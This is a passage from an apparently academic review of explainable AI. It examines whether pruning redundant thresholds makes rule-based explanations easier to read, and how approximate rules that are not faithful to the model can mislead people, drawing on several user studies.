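A rule can also seem incomplete because it gives no reason for its conditions. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), an experiment on loan decisions, 12 participants called rule-based explanations useful and easy to understand. However, 12 said the rules were hard to understand because they came without reasoning, a problem that removing conditions wouldn't fix.

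### Would pruning thresholds help readers?

None of these experiments tested people on the same rule before and after pruning, so we have to rely on related evidence.

The closest evidence on removing implied tests comes from Piltaver and colleagues, whose participants took longer when they had to read more tests to reach a leaf. A redundant threshold is one more test to read, but each test in their trees gave participants new information about the animal. Someone who has just read "age above 40" might skip over "age above 30" at once, or might stop to wonder why it's there. Lage and colleagues' study of repeated conditions is a weaker comparison, because they repeated the same condition in different rules, not different thresholds on one feature in the same rule.

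The closest evidence for stating one interval instead of several thresholds comes from interviews that Bin Rawshan and colleagues held with 24 students. One student recalled a path that tested whether alcohol was below 11, then another feature, then whether alcohol was above 9.8. "Alcohol between 9.8 and 11" would put both limits in one place. Another student compared a value with 0.56 when the right threshold was 0.72. In their computer model of memory, the researchers assume that such mix-ups are more likely when several tests use the same feature. If that is right, intervals should help people who work from memory, but the study didn't test intervals.

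Condition counts are little help here. "Alcohol between 9.8 and 11" is one condition if we count intervals and two if we count thresholds, so removing one threshold either leaves the count unchanged or halves it.

LEURN's explainer also merges contributions. In the interviews, people who used weights often rounded the numbers or ignored the small ones, and one found it hard to decide when the total was close to zero. A shorter list of contributions would give them less to add up. But it could encourage them to read each number as the effect of changing that feature. That reading was wrong for the loan applicant whose score fell when income rose. The experiment on wines and mushrooms can't settle this, because participants who used both rules and weights saw only one of them at a time.

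Pruning could even make some rules less convincing, though this is a bigger concern when removing unneeded conditions, like the income condition in the loan tree, than when removing redundant thresholds. The longer rules in the plausibility experiment mentioned additional features, which readers may have taken as additional evidence. A second, looser threshold on the same feature adds no such evidence.

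### When a convincing rule is wrong about the model

A reader who applies an unfaithful rule correctly can still be wrong about the model's output. With NeuroRule's short rules for breast cancer, readers would make this error for at least one in six of the patients outside the training range. A rule with one condition doesn't show these exceptions, and because it is easy to apply, readers may have little reason to look for them.

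Bin Rawshan and colleagues provide some evidence of the problem. In a second task, participants had to change one feature of a wine so that the network's prediction changed. Those who had learned from the tree succeeded only 26.8% of the time, compared with 43.6% for those who had learned from weights. The tree agreed with the network on 90% of the original wines, but the network's prediction apparently didn't change at the tree's thresholds. In the researchers' simulations, moving a value further past the threshold worked more often. The tree wasn't the only cause, since they estimate that people reused an earlier change in about 43% of trials. A loan applicant could be misled in the same way. If an approximate rule uses the threshold "income above 50", raising an income from 49 to 51 may not change the lender's decision.

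Less accurate explanations also make it harder to work out what a model does. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people learned to predict an AI's decisions about time series. Afterwards, 14 participants could state the AI's rule when the explanations were 100% correct, 17 at 85%, four at 70% and two at 55%. The scoring was lenient, since a brief mention of "peaks" could count as correct, but the drop below 85% is large. Participants did no worse at 85% than at 100%, which suggests that people can tolerate a few errors.

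The evidence is less clear on whether rules persuade people to accept wrong predictions. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* reports that in user studies, rule-based explanations often increased people's reliance on an AI even when it was wrong. But *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) describes an experiment on business process predictions in which rule-based explanations had no significant effect on how often people agreed with the AI or how confident they were.

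Readers may still misjudge a rule when they are told how accurate it is. In a further experiment, Fürnkranz and colleagues told participants how many films each rule covered and how often it was right. One rule was right for 518 of 995 films, or 52%, and another for 29 of 55, or 53%. The second figure is much less certain because it comes from fewer films. Across all the pairs of rules, people tended to prefer the one with the higher percentage, but the number of films had no significant effect. If readers treat fidelity the same way, they will find "95% fidelity" equally convincing whether it was measured on 20 cases or 20,000.
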